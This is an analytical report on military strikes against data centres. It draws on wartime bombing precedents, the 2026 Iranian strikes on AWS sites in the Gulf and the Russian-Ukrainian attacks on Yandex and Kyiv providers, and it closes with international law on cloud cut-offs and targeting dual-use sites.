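| Training site | Builds future models | After months | Another large group of connected chips | Slow if chips are scarce |
| Site that runs models | Answers users' requests | At once | Other sites with the model and spare chips | Quick for users with priority |
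| General cloud region | Runs software and stores records for many customers | At once, for customers with no copy elsewhere | Other regions | Hours to never, depending on the customer |
| Portable unit | Serves one military unit in the field | At once, but locally | Another unit, or a distant cloud | Quick if spares are nearby |

A training site is a poor target for planners who want to affect current fighting, because the models it has already produced run elsewhere. But it is hard to replace, since small amounts of spare capacity scattered across many sites cannot do the work of thousands of connected chips.

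When a data centre that runs AI models is disabled, users notice immediately. But a trained model can run at many sites at once, and a government can give its own work priority on the remaining machines. An attacker might therefore have to disable much of a country's computing to deprive its army of a model, and civilian users would run out of capacity long before the army did.

A general cloud region is the hardest to assess from outside. It may hold a hospital's records, a shop's website and an army's spare-parts system, and an attacker usually cannot see which customers keep copies elsewhere. A portable unit is easier to understand but does so little that its loss affects only the troops around it.

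Some sites fit more than one row. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Ukraine struck three data centres of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, two of which provide everyday cloud services and also train and run AI.

### Ball bearings, oil and electricity

In 1943 American planners thought German industry depended on ball bearings, which nearly every machine needs. About half of Germany's came from plants around the town of Schweinfurt. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Strategic Bombing Surveys*, which drew on captured records and interviews with German officials, reports that after the first raid, on 17 August, output at Schweinfurt fell to 35% of its earlier level in September. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and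 did not return for four months.

The Germans used the pause to disperse production, drew on large stocks and redesigned equipment to use other types of bearing. The machine tools had survived much better than the buildings around them. The planners were right that Germany could not fight without bearings, but they misjudged how quickly it would run out. By the autumn of 1944 output was back to its old level despite further raids, and the Survey found no evidence that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

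The attacks on Germany's oil supply went differently. Germany was already short of fuel and depended heavily on a small number of synthetic fuel plants, which were too large and complicated to split up and move easily. The plants were producing 316,000 tons a month when the attacks on them began in May 1944. The heaviest raids came after the Normandy landings, and by September monthly output had fallen to 17,000 tons. The government put as many as 350,000 people to work repairing, dispersing and rebuilding the plants.

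Repairs were fast. The largest plant, Leuna, was partly working about ten days after the first attack, and it restarted two days after a raid in July. But the Allies bombed it 22 times in all, and over the year it averaged 9% of its capacity. They dropped about 18,000 tons of bombs on it, 50% more than on the whole ball-bearing industry. Germany used up its fuel stocks in about six months. In early 1945 it massed 1,200 tanks against the Russians at a bridgehead on the Vistula, where the tanks ran out of petrol and were overrun.

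Other differences between 1943 and 1944 make it hard to compare the two kinds of target. The Allies were much stronger by 1944, with long-range fighters to escort their bombers, and they dropped more than three times as many bombs on Germany in the second half of that year as in all of 1943. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey notes that attacks on a target that had poor results in 1943 might have achieved a great deal in 1944. Germany also lost its Romanian oil when Soviet troops arrived in August 1944. *The Long Arm of the US Strategic Bombing Survey*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, points out that the German economy still had spare capacity in 1943 because the government had not fully mobilised it.

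The fuel campaign also cut German farmers' supply of nitrogen before it caused a shortage of explosives. The oil plants made most of Germany's nitrogen, which goes into both fertiliser and explosives. As supplies fell, the government protected ammunition production by cutting farmers' share from 54% to a planned 25% and then to nothing. Explosives ran short only at the end of 1944, when the nitrogen that could be diverted from farmers was nearly exhausted. A government that lost part of its compute would probably also cut civilian use first to protect military use.

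In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraq's electricity system, which had unusually large spare capacity. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems*, Major Thomas Griffith's study for the US Air Force, puts Iraq's generating capacity at 9,500 megawatts and its peak demand at only slightly more than half of that. In principle, Iraq could have lost nearly half its generating capacity before anyone went without power.

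The coalition damaged far more than half of Iraq's generating plants. *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016), a post on the blog Musings on Iraq, cites a Harvard report that the war damaged 17 of 20 plants, 11 of them beyond repair, and that four months later Iraq could generate only 20–25% of what it could before the war. If both sets of figures are right, that was somewhat less than half of the pre-war peak demand. Recovery estimates made during the fighting were even less reliable. *Baghdad May Not Have Full Power for a Year*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an Iraqi engineer told Reuters in February that the city would wait at least a year for full power, but nobody could confirm the damage he described.

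The planners who targeted Iraq's power supply wanted to paralyse the leadership and switch off military equipment such as radar. Iraq's air defenders fell back on backup generators, according to the historian Richard Davis. The generators' fluctuating output was bad for sensitive electronics, so the attack did cause the military some trouble. Civilians had fewer alternatives, and disease spread as water purification and sewage plants stopped. Griffith concluded that attacking national power systems brings minimal military benefit and can backfire politically, and he advised the United States to stop doing it.

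An ordinary cloud service resembles the bearings, since a prepared customer has copies and can move. A large training site is more like the synthetic oil plants, because it is hard to disperse and few companies make the chips. Even then, an attacker would have to stop the owner from rebuilding, either by striking repeatedly or by cutting off the supply of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the Yandex strikes to set back Russian AI partly because Yandex's three supercomputers run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

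### When zones fail together

Cloud providers build redundancy against accidents, which are very unlikely to disable several availability zones at once if they are independent. Suppose a region has three zones, and independent faults put each one out of action 1% of the time. The chance that two particular zones are down while the third works is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000099. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two zones are down is 0.000297. The chance that all three are down is 0.000001, so at least two are down about 0.03% of the time.

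At least two zones are therefore down together about 0.03% of the time, or roughly two and a half hours a year. A customer that relied on a single zone would lose 88 hours a year, while one that could run on any one surviving zone would lose about half a minute.

Multiplying the zones' chances of failure is valid only if a failure in one zone doesn't make failures in the others more likely. This is roughly true of fires and electrical faults, because the zones have separate buildings and power supplies. It is a poor assumption for an attack, since an enemy who wants to disable the region will aim at several zones, perhaps on the same night.

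If attacks put two zones out of action together for another 1% of the time, the total would rise from 0.03% to about 1.03%. That is nearly four days a year, and some 35 times the figure for faults alone. The damage would also be uneven from year to year. A region that goes ten years without an attack and then loses two zones for five weeks has the same average, but few businesses could wait out the five weeks.

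A copy in a distant region helps more than one in a third zone nearby, because the attacker would have to reach both places. After Iranian drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, AWS could not recover data that customers had kept only in two of the damaged facilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but most customers restarted in other regions. Distant copies are less useful if the second region lacks capacity for everyone who needs it at once, or if a control plane that both regions depend on fails.

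### Four aims

Whether a strike on a data centre succeeds depends on the attacker's aim, which could be to hinder current military operations, slow the enemy's AI development, punish the public or send a signal.

An attacker who wants to hinder operations has to find a data centre that is doing military work now and has no ready substitute for that work. Just Security argues that destroying one data centre brings only a limited advantage if an army keeps its data in several. Outsiders may not learn whether a strike disrupted military work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence work and target identification during the war with Iran. Nobody has shown that the strikes in the Gulf interrupted this use.

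Setting back future AI takes longer and makes more sense in a long rivalry than in a crisis. Griffith accepted attacks on electricity only as a way to reduce weapons production in a war of attrition against a self-sufficient country with no outside help. Few countries meet that condition in computing. A country that loses a training site can rent chips abroad, buy them through middlemen or use an ally's models, unless an embargo also blocks those options.

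Punishing the public is technically easier, because a general cloud region supports so much of daily life, but it has the weakest record of changing policy. Bombing Iraq's electricity supply in 1991 left Iraqis without clean water, yet Griffith found no case for bombing electricity to break morale or pressure leaders. The 1973 oil embargo failed for a related reason, since the people it hurt did not make the policy the Arab states wanted to change.

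Signalling needs the least destruction. A strike on one building can show that the attacker is able and willing to hit others, and the audience may include companies deciding where to build. But the other side has to understand what would make the attacks stop. Kahn reports that Iran's Fars News Agency explained the strike in Bahrain as an attempt "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military. That explanation contains no demand anyone could comply with. It also reverses the usual order of targeting, because planners are supposed to know what a site does before they attack it.

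Attackers often have more than one aim and may not admit to all of them. During the 1991 war, American briefers described the bombing of Iraq as a campaign against its offensive military power. That June, Gellman (1991) reported in *Allied Air War Struck Broadly in Iraq* that the campaign's purposes had been broader, and that Pentagon officials now more readily acknowledged the harm to Iraq's economy and civilians.

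## The strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, counts this as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscaler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. In the autumn Russia and Ukraine also attacked each other's data centres. Before 2026, planners had to guess how quickly customers would recover from such strikes and whether the side under attack would give way. There is now some evidence on both questions, but most of it comes from attackers and owners, who benefit from exaggerating and understating the damage respectively.

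### The Gulf, March to October

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases.

AWS at first said only that unidentified objects had hit one UAE site and started a fire, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. Late on 2 March, AWS confirmed that drones had struck two UAE sites directly and that another drone had landed near a site in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and the water used to put out the fires caused further damage.

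Two of the UAE region's three availability zones went down, and the Bahrain region lost one. Basic AWS products failed, including rented servers, storage and databases, and so did other companies' services that depended on them. Careem, a taxi and delivery app, had problems, as did the payment companies Hubpay and Alaan and three of the UAE's largest banks. AWS told customers to move their work out of both regions.

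Two days after the strikes, *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) described the disruption as local and limited compared with the worldwide failures caused by AWS software faults. AWS also reported progress on recovery in the UAE, but the progress did not last.

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor, said the military keeps its more sensitive cloud data inside the United States, but that the strikes might have affected contractors' data. Iran's explanation covered only Bahrain, although the March strikes did more damage in the UAE.

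Ten days later Iran widened its threats. The news agency Tasnim published a list of around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to the digital-rights group SMEX. Tasnim argued that companies supplying technology to the Israeli military were legitimate targets. There is no confirmed strike on a Microsoft data centre, but Pure DC, a British data-centre operator, suffered damage at one of its UAE sites and paused all its investment in the region.

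SMEX cites civil-society reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guards. SMEX mentions no confirmation from either government. It gives no dates for the strikes, so it is unclear from its account which side hit a data centre first.

Iran attacked AWS in Bahrain again later in March and in April. The Revolutionary Guards claimed an attack on an AWS building, and Bahrain's interior ministry reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack. Iranian state media claimed the data centre had been "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. AWS has confirmed only that the April disruption reached a second zone, which put the whole Bahrain region out of service.

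In April Iran also threatened Stargate UAE, a huge AI campus planned for Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity. Iran is not known to have struck it.

On 15 September AWS gave its fullest account of the losses, which Reuters covered in *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, published in The Times of Israel. AWS could not restore the Bahrain region, or anything that customers had kept only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two zones, including one that had kept running on 1 March. It promised updates on the UAE in the coming months and on Bahrain in early 2027.

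On 13 October Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if fighting resumed.

### Russia's strikes on Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine had attacked each other's infrastructure for years before they began striking data centres. Russia had bombed Ukraine's power grid, and Ukraine had caused a fuel crisis in Russia by hitting oil refineries, according to an Associated Press story carried by KSAT. A pro-war Russian blogger known as Art Jockey says both sides had treated data centres as an informal red line, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*.

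Xinhua's *Russia strikes Ukraine's largest military data center* (2026) reported that on 17 September Russia's defence ministry claimed to have hit the largest data centre running servers for Ukraine's military. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, lists many of the later attacks. The purposes in the table below are the ministry's claims. The site in the 17 September claim may appear twice, because the ministry did not name it.

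| Date in 2026 | Site | Purpose, according to Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Unnamed | Processing and storing military data |
| September | De Novo, Kyiv | Processing intelligence |
| September | New-Telco | Exchanging the defence ministry's internet traffic |
| September | United DC | International communications for Ukraine's security services |
| Late September | Omega Telecom, Vodafone and Kyivstar, Kyiv | Fast internet for the armed forces |
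| Early October | A data centre of the bank UkrSibbank, Kyiv | Storing and processing intelligence |
| 11 October | Unnamed | Use by the military |
| November | MKM Telecom | Military communications |
| 2 December | A data centre in Dnipro | Processing intelligence and satellite images |

The row for 11 October comes from a ministry statement reported by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, in *Russian Forces Hit Data Centers Used by Ukraine's Military* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Moscow Reports Strikes on Oil Facilities and a Data Center in Ukraine* covers the November strike. Most of the named owners are telephone, internet or hosting companies with many civilian customers. They may well have served the military too, but the ministry's claims are weak evidence of how much.

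The best-documented attack took place in Kyiv on 23 September. It damaged a data centre that held network equipment for the internet provider UTELS, interrupted the cloud service Fex.net and disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households. Two days later President Zelensky said the government had decided to better protect data centres and communications.

On 27 September Russia's defence ministry said that new strikes in Kyiv had forced Ukrainian soldiers into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The ministry was describing damage it said Russia had already done. The remark was incomplete as a threat because the ministry gave Ukraine no condition for ending the attacks.

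### Ukraine's strikes on Russia

On 8 October Ukrainian drones hit a Yandex data centre at Sasovo in the Ryazan region. At about 4 p.m. that day many websites and banking services became unreachable, especially in Moscow and St Petersburg. "We always respond in kind," Zelensky said.

The next strike, on 9 October, targeted Yandex's largest data centre, in an industrial park in the Kaluga region. The Ukrainian drone maker Fire Point announced the strike that day, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), and the Associated Press gives the same date. Reports differ on the date, perhaps partly because Xinhua's story appeared on 10 October. Fire Point said the drones had disabled part of the site.

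On 11 October drones hit a third Yandex data centre, in Vladimir, and stopped it completely. Yandex had six data centres, according to the Russian news outlet RBC (cited in UA.News' *Yandex has hidden its supercomputers following drone attacks*), so Ukraine had hit half of them in four days. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* puts the number of Russian data centres struck in October, across three companies, at about five.

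Yandex had practised losing one data centre. Such an exercise, like the redundancy of a cloud region, relies on the other data centres having room for the displaced work, and by 11 October there were only three others.

The other two strikes had less visible effects. On 14 October drones hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building in Balakovo in the Saratov region. The bank said its services were running normally. On 18 October a drone hit a data centre near St Petersburg belonging to VK, which runs Russia's equivalent of Facebook. VK also said its services were working, although users reported problems to Downdetector, a site that tracks outages.

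Art Jockey had warned on 12 October that an attack on Sberbank's main services could make depositors panic and withdraw their money. The Balakovo strike did not test this, because customers did not yet rely on the building.

### Outages and civilian harm

Yandex runs a search engine, taxis, food delivery, payments, maps, online shopping and a large cloud business. When its data centres failed, Russians lost many of these services at once. The failure also affected companies that rent its cloud, including the online retailer Wildberries and the supermarket chains Pyaterochka and Magnit.

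Yandex engineers described the recovery in a broadcast on 2 December, which Vedomosti summarised in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). They restored access to money and payments first, then to loans and transaction histories. Some taxi drivers took bookings by telephone and received addresses by text message. Yandex's key services did not return until the end of October.

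The Associated Press had reported on 22 October that Yandex restored most key cloud services within days. The two accounts describe different kinds of recovery. A shop can reopen its website once it has a working server, but a person whose photographs are stored on damaged equipment may wait weeks for them.

On 11 October, traffic from Yandex's search network fell 99% below its usual level and traffic from its cloud network fell 90%, according to an analysis by Cloudflare, an American company that carries traffic for many websites. *След ударите по „Яндекс“ руските ботове не спрели работа*, in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, gives the fullest account of Cloudflare's figures. On 15 October, traffic from both networks was still at 10% to 15% of normal, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malicious Russian disinformation bot traffic barely flinches*.

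Cloudflare counted the requests that Yandex's machines sent to websites on Cloudflare's network. The 99% drop in those requests is a good sign that the machines had stopped, but it does not mean that Russians lost 99% of their internet services, and it is weak evidence of how many people could not pay for groceries.

The recorded harm in all three places is mostly to money, work and daily routine. A Moscow taxi driver told the Associated Press that he had cancelled several rides after long waits because he could not contact the passengers. Russia's commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings and lost access to databases. The strikes disrupted banking and payments in the Gulf, and home internet and television broadcasts in Kyiv.

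SMEX warns that a hospital without its patient records could make fatal mistakes. It presents this as a danger of future attacks and does not report that it happened in the Gulf. Such harm is hard to trace, because a delayed operation has no obvious link to a data centre in another city.

The strikes may also have disrupted services in Central Asia. Yandex is a leading internet company in many former Soviet countries, so a failure in Vladimir could have stopped a taxi app or a payment in one of them, but how often this happened is not publicly known. There is better evidence that some business is moving out of Russia. TechRadar cites a Russian cloud executive who says interest in data centres in Kazakhstan has grown, and two other industry sources who say some companies have already moved work abroad.

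### Data nobody could restore

In November Yandex said it had restored access to 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the other 2.84%, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). It blamed the loss on critical damage to equipment and the lack of backups on its platform. It said customers who had used its backup tools lost no data.

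The percentage does not show how many customers lost data. Yandex has not said whether the loss was spread across many companies, which would have lost a few files each, or concentrated in a few, which may have lost everything. Yandex Disk, its storage service for ordinary users, did better because it keeps copies of each file at different sites. By the end of November Yandex had restored access to 99.99% of the data on Yandex Disk and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost.

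AWS has not published a percentage for the Gulf. It began advising its Bahrain customers to leave after the first zone was damaged in March, so most had moved before the region went down in April. They had about a month's warning, whereas Yandex's customers had three days between the first strike and the third. AWS says most UAE customers also restarted elsewhere.

Immediately after the second strike, Yandex added a clause to its terms disclaiming liability for outages caused by drones, shelling or other military action, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*. The clause leaves customers to bear the cost of such outages. Yandex later switched on backups by default for new virtual machines, which makes a large data loss less likely, although customers can turn them off.

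### The supercomputers that survived

For more than two weeks, outside experts assumed that Ukraine had badly damaged Yandex's three supercomputers, which the company uses to train AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were at Sasovo, and Galushkin was at Vladimir. Satellite images showed serious damage to Yandex's sites. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet-freedom group, told the Associated Press that it was hard to expect anything to be intact, since soot alone can ruin electronics.

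On 26 October Yandex said that all three of its supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, in a statement quoted by Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The supercomputers were not yet running again, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

This account comes from Yandex, which has an interest in reassuring investors and customers. But Yandex admitted two weeks later that it had permanently lost customers' data, which makes a complete cover-up of the hardware losses somewhat less likely. Most of the gloomy forecasts came before the statement, including one from the Council on Foreign Relations about chips that Russia could not easily replace, and if Yandex is right, it does not need to replace them.

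The strikes still delayed Russian AI somewhat. Yandex could not train models on the machines while it was moving them, and some of the power and cooling equipment the machines had used was probably damaged. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that the strikes would set Russian AI back significantly. The Council on Foreign Relations expects hardly any effect on the global AI race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

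The move also showed that the equipment in a data centre can be relocated, although data centres are usually described as immobile targets. Within 18 days of the first strike, Yandex had moved the most valuable computers to new sites. An attacker who wanted to stop the training would have to find those sites.

### Restarting and rebuilding

Estimates of how long Russia would need to recover ranged from days to years, largely because they covered different tasks. Yandex opened a new availability zone in 13 days by using a different location, which it has not disclosed. Its engineers say opening a zone normally takes months. The new zone was enough to get many customers working again.

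*Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (The Insider, 2026) cites an industry source who told the newspaper Kommersant that deliveries of replacement equipment could take up to six months. Klimarev thought that sanctions and the worldwide shortage of advanced chips might make full repairs impossible, though he said so before Yandex reported that its supercomputers were safe.

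AWS is richer than Yandex and can legally buy any chip it wants, yet six months after the first strikes it could not give a date for restoring either Gulf region. The risk of another attack probably explains the difference more than engineering does. A company has little reason to rush to install expensive machines in a building that Iran has hit and may hit again. Yandex had more reason to hurry because most of its customers and data are in Russia, and it could not move them to a region on another continent.

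### Signs of a military effect

There is no public evidence from either campaign that an army fought worse because it lost a data centre. Russia's ministry claims to have interrupted Ukrainian soldiers' internet access, but Ukrainian troops have relied on Starlink since 2022, so an outage at a Kyiv provider would not necessarily affect troops at the front. The effect on offices and headquarters further back could be larger, and Ukraine has a reason not to publish it.

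If the strikes affect Russia's military, it will most likely be through resources shared with the commercial sector. Bendett says the armed forces' AI programmes have traditionally run separately from commercial ones but depend on some of the same computing, advanced chips and civilian specialists. Russia had also announced a plan to give AI developers data from drone attacks to train models on. Bendett says a shortage of commercial computing could delay that work, though this looks less likely now that Yandex says its supercomputers survived.

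There is even less evidence in the Gulf case. Nobody outside the US government and AWS can check whether the Bahrain site was doing military work. If Gorman is right about where the sensitive data was, Iran could have hit the building it was aiming for without affecting that work.

### The rumour about Russian bots

The claim that the October strikes had reduced pro-Russian bot activity spread faster than any other claim about their effects. On 11 October a public Cloudflare chart showed automated traffic from Yandex falling almost to nothing. Social media users took this to mean that Ukraine had knocked out the "troll factories" that spread Russian propaganda. InternetUA's *Після ударів по дата-центрах Яндекса різко впав бот-трафік* (2026) reports that Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, suggested a link to online activity around the German far-right party AfD, and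 that another user pointed to a 56% fall in AfD-related activity. Zelensky also said that the strikes had reduced pro-Russian bot activity.

The chart was real, but it did not measure propaganda. Cloudflare uses "bot" for any program that sends automated requests to websites. Olga Belogolova, who used to oversee Meta's policy on influence operations, points out in UA.News' *Cloudflare found no evidence that Russian influence operations stopped* that these bots are not trolls, and that influence operations do not usually run on Yandex's machines.

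Yandex's search engine sends huge numbers of automated requests because it has to read websites to index them. Radauskas gave this explanation on 12 October in *Yandex bot traffic drop isn’t a Russian bot farm collapse* (2026), and Cloudflare supported it with detailed data two days later in *Yandex outage* (2026). Cloudflare had verified 93.6% of the bot requests from the search network as legitimate. Newspapers and other publishers saw the largest fall in visits because Yandex had stopped indexing their articles.

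Yandex's cloud network was more suspicious. About 95% of its requests came from bots, and Cloudflare had verified none of them as legitimate. After the strikes, scans for security holes from this network fell by 93%, at least for a while.

The most telling evidence comes from a gambling company that uses Cloudflare. Before the strikes, somebody was using Yandex's cloud to send it large numbers of automated requests. On 8 October these stopped, and requests with the same technical fingerprint and the same odd web addresses began arriving from other Russian hosting companies. Bot traffic from Russia to gambling sites rose by 1.4% that week. The operator had rented machines elsewhere, as any prepared cloud customer would.

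Cloudflare then checked traffic to social networks, which fell by 0.6% from Russian internet addresses and rose by 1.2% worldwide. It also checked automated posting, replying and liking on one platform, where bot traffic fell by 5.7% from Russian addresses and rose by 1.1% worldwide. Cloudflare considered none of these changes unusual.

A collapse is unlikely in any case, because Yandex's search and cloud networks together sent about 9% of the bot requests that came from Russia and about 0.06% of the world's. A propaganda campaign could still matter at that scale, since a few thousand posts need very little traffic, but the fall in the chart would not show it.

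The chart behind the AfD figure also contains clear errors, and a German technology outlet found that online discussion had declined in general, not just around one party, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services*. Cloudflare sees only the traffic that crosses its own network and says it cannot rule out every connection, but its data remove the main reason people had for believing the story.

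### Whether anyone gave way

Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks Russia carried out its strikes because it was looking for new ways to press Ukraine after its ground offensives had fallen short. Ukraine is not known to have offered any concession. It retaliated by hitting Sasovo 15 days after the attack on UTELS, and Zelensky linked the two strikes when he spoke of responding in kind.

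If Ukraine meant to make Russia stop, it did not succeed either. Russia claimed new strikes on data centres on the day of the Vladimir attack, and more in November and December. On 14 October Fire Point made its own threat on social media: "You didn't think it would end with Yandex, did you?"

The order of events supports Art Jockey's view that Putin removed a restraint on Ukraine by acting first, but the restraint might not have lasted anyway. Both countries had been adding new kinds of target for years, and Ukraine was already hitting Russian refineries and warehouses. Data centres were an attractive next target for Ukraine because so much of Russian daily life depended on Yandex services running in a few buildings.

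Analysts disagree about whether Moscow foresaw the consequences. Trach says that Russian data centres look more vulnerable than Ukrainian ones and that Russia appears willing to accept the risk. Bendett thinks the Russians did not expect matters to go so far so fast. The government's actions in October fit Bendett's view better. The digital development minister began discussing protection with the defence ministry only on 12 October, after three sites had burned, and a regional governor soon proposed putting data centres in disused quarries.

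The policies that did change were defensive. On 2 November Putin signed a decree obliging commercial data-centre operators to set aside 10% of their capacity for approved services during attacks or internet shutdowns. This takes capacity from ordinary customers, much as wartime Germany took nitrogen from farmers to make explosives. Klimarev expects the strikes to make the authorities relax internet controls, however, so that companies can store data abroad.

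In the Gulf, Iran had more influence on businesses than on governments. The war was still going on in September, and the United States is not known to have changed its conduct because of the damage to AWS. But Pure DC stopped investing, insurance in the region became more expensive, and the UAE began revising its plans for a major AI campus. OpenAI had not signed its lease there by September, more than a year after the project was announced, although the strikes may not be the only reason.

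Iran's October warning was better suited to coercion than its earlier statements, because Iran specified that it would attack again if the fighting resumed, so an opponent could avoid new attacks by not resuming it. But the threat has lost some of its force since March. Most AWS customers in Bahrain and the UAE have moved their workloads elsewhere, so another strike on the same buildings would do them much less harm. The main things still at risk are other companies' data centres, the cables and the campuses that investors have yet to build.

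## What international law says about cut-offs and strikes

International law restricts strikes much more tightly than cut-offs. A government usually breaks no general rule by ordering a cloud provider to stop serving a foreign customer, though it may break a treaty. To bomb the customer's data centre, it needs a legal right to use force, and it must also comply with separate rules on what it may attack and how much civilian harm it may cause.

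### Economic pressure and unlawful intervention

States may not intervene in each other's internal or foreign affairs. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave the standard definition of intervention in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It had also put economic pressure on the country by stopping aid in 1981, cutting Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and banning trade between the two countries in May 1985.

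The Court defined unlawful intervention as coercion over a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy. It found that American support for the rebels met this definition but that the economic measures did not. The judges added that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or another specific obligation requires it. The United States had signed a commercial treaty with Nicaragua in 1956, and the Court held that the trade embargo violated it.

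A home state that orders a cloud cut-off has no general duty to let its companies serve foreigners, but it may have promised market access in a trade agreement. Many members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have made such promises for computer services. WTO rules let a government break these promises to protect its essential security interests in a war or other international emergency. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could review a government's use of this kind of exception, but the United States disputes this. A government can also justify breaking a treaty as a countermeasure, which is a proportionate response to another state's unlawful act, intended to make that state stop.

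The Court barely explained why the economic measures were lawful, and it did not rule that economic pressure could never be coercive. In 1970 the UN General Assembly had declared that no state may use economic measures to force another to subordinate its sovereign rights. The American lawyers Jordan Paust and Albert Blaustein argued in 1974 that the Arab oil embargo was illegal, and Ibrahim Shihata, a lawyer at a Kuwaiti development fund, defended it in an article the same year. Almost every year since 1992, the General Assembly has also called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba. None of these resolutions, including the 1970 declaration, is binding, and governments still use sanctions freely.

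The legality of a cut-off depends on what the sender demands as well as on the harm it causes. In the invented crisis over Port Sella, Varland cut off Tarsia's cloud access to make it withdraw its ships from an island. If the ships were preparing an invasion, Tarsia had no right to keep them there, so the demand did not concern a matter it could decide freely. If Varland had demanded a new election law instead, Tarsia would have a much stronger case that the cut-off was unlawful, especially if it had stopped Tarsia's payment system.

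### Why a cut-off is not an armed attack

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other but allows them to defend themselves against an "armed attack". When governments drafted the Charter in 1945, they rejected a Brazilian proposal to extend the ban on force to economic measures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force and held that even supplying rebels with weapons did not qualify. A state that loses its cloud access therefore cannot normally claim self-defence as a reason to bomb the provider's home state, though it can retaliate with economic measures of its own.

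Some governments think severe digital harm could amount to force even without an explosion. In 2019 the Dutch government said it could not rule this out for a cyber operation with very serious financial or economic effects. A cyber operation usually interferes with someone else's computers, whereas a provider that closes an account withdraws a service that runs on its own. This distinction would be less convincing if the provider's home state shut down hospital software knowing that patients would die. No international court has ruled on such a case.

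During a war, "attack" also has a broader meaning that covers any act of violence against the enemy. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) discusses the consequences of governments interpreting the word differently. Germany includes harmful effects on communication and information systems, even without physical damage. Under that definition, a country at war that used a provider's control plane to disable an enemy hospital's records might be carrying out an attack. The separate duty to respect and protect medical services would apply whether or not it was an attack.

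### The two-part test

The law on when a state may go to war is separate from the law of armed conflict, which governs how it fights. Just Security notes that the law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so a state acting in self-defence can still choose an unlawful target. When Iran bombed an American company's data centre in the UAE, it also used force against the UAE and started an armed conflict with it, because the attack was on Emirati soil.

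Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main test for targets. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. All other objects are civilian, and the protocol prohibits attacks on them. A dual-use object, which serves military and civilian users, is therefore a military objective if it meets both conditions.

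For a commercial data centre, the relevant words are usually "use", meaning what it is used for now, and "purpose", meaning what someone intends to use it for. Just Security lists intelligence processing, operational planning and running military AI as clear examples of an effective contribution. A contract between the owner and an army is not enough, because the particular building has to be used for the military work. A building that held only personnel records for civilian park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not qualify.

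Common ownership does not make several sites one target. Ukraine struck two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries in July 2026. *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law*, published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US military academy West Point, argues that evidence about some warehouses would justify attacking only those warehouses. An air defence network can sometimes count as a single target because its parts work together for a military purpose, but sharing an owner serves no such purpose. The same reasoning undermines Iran's list of around 30 sites linked to American technology companies.

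Past military use alone does not make a data centre a lawful target. The Intercept discusses an Amazon data centre in Indiana that was used to help build Claude, a model that American forces reportedly used in the war with Iran. The legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos told The Intercept that the site could become a target if it were currently training the model for military operations, for example by improving how it classifies objects. Destroying the site after the training was over would not stop American forces from using the model.

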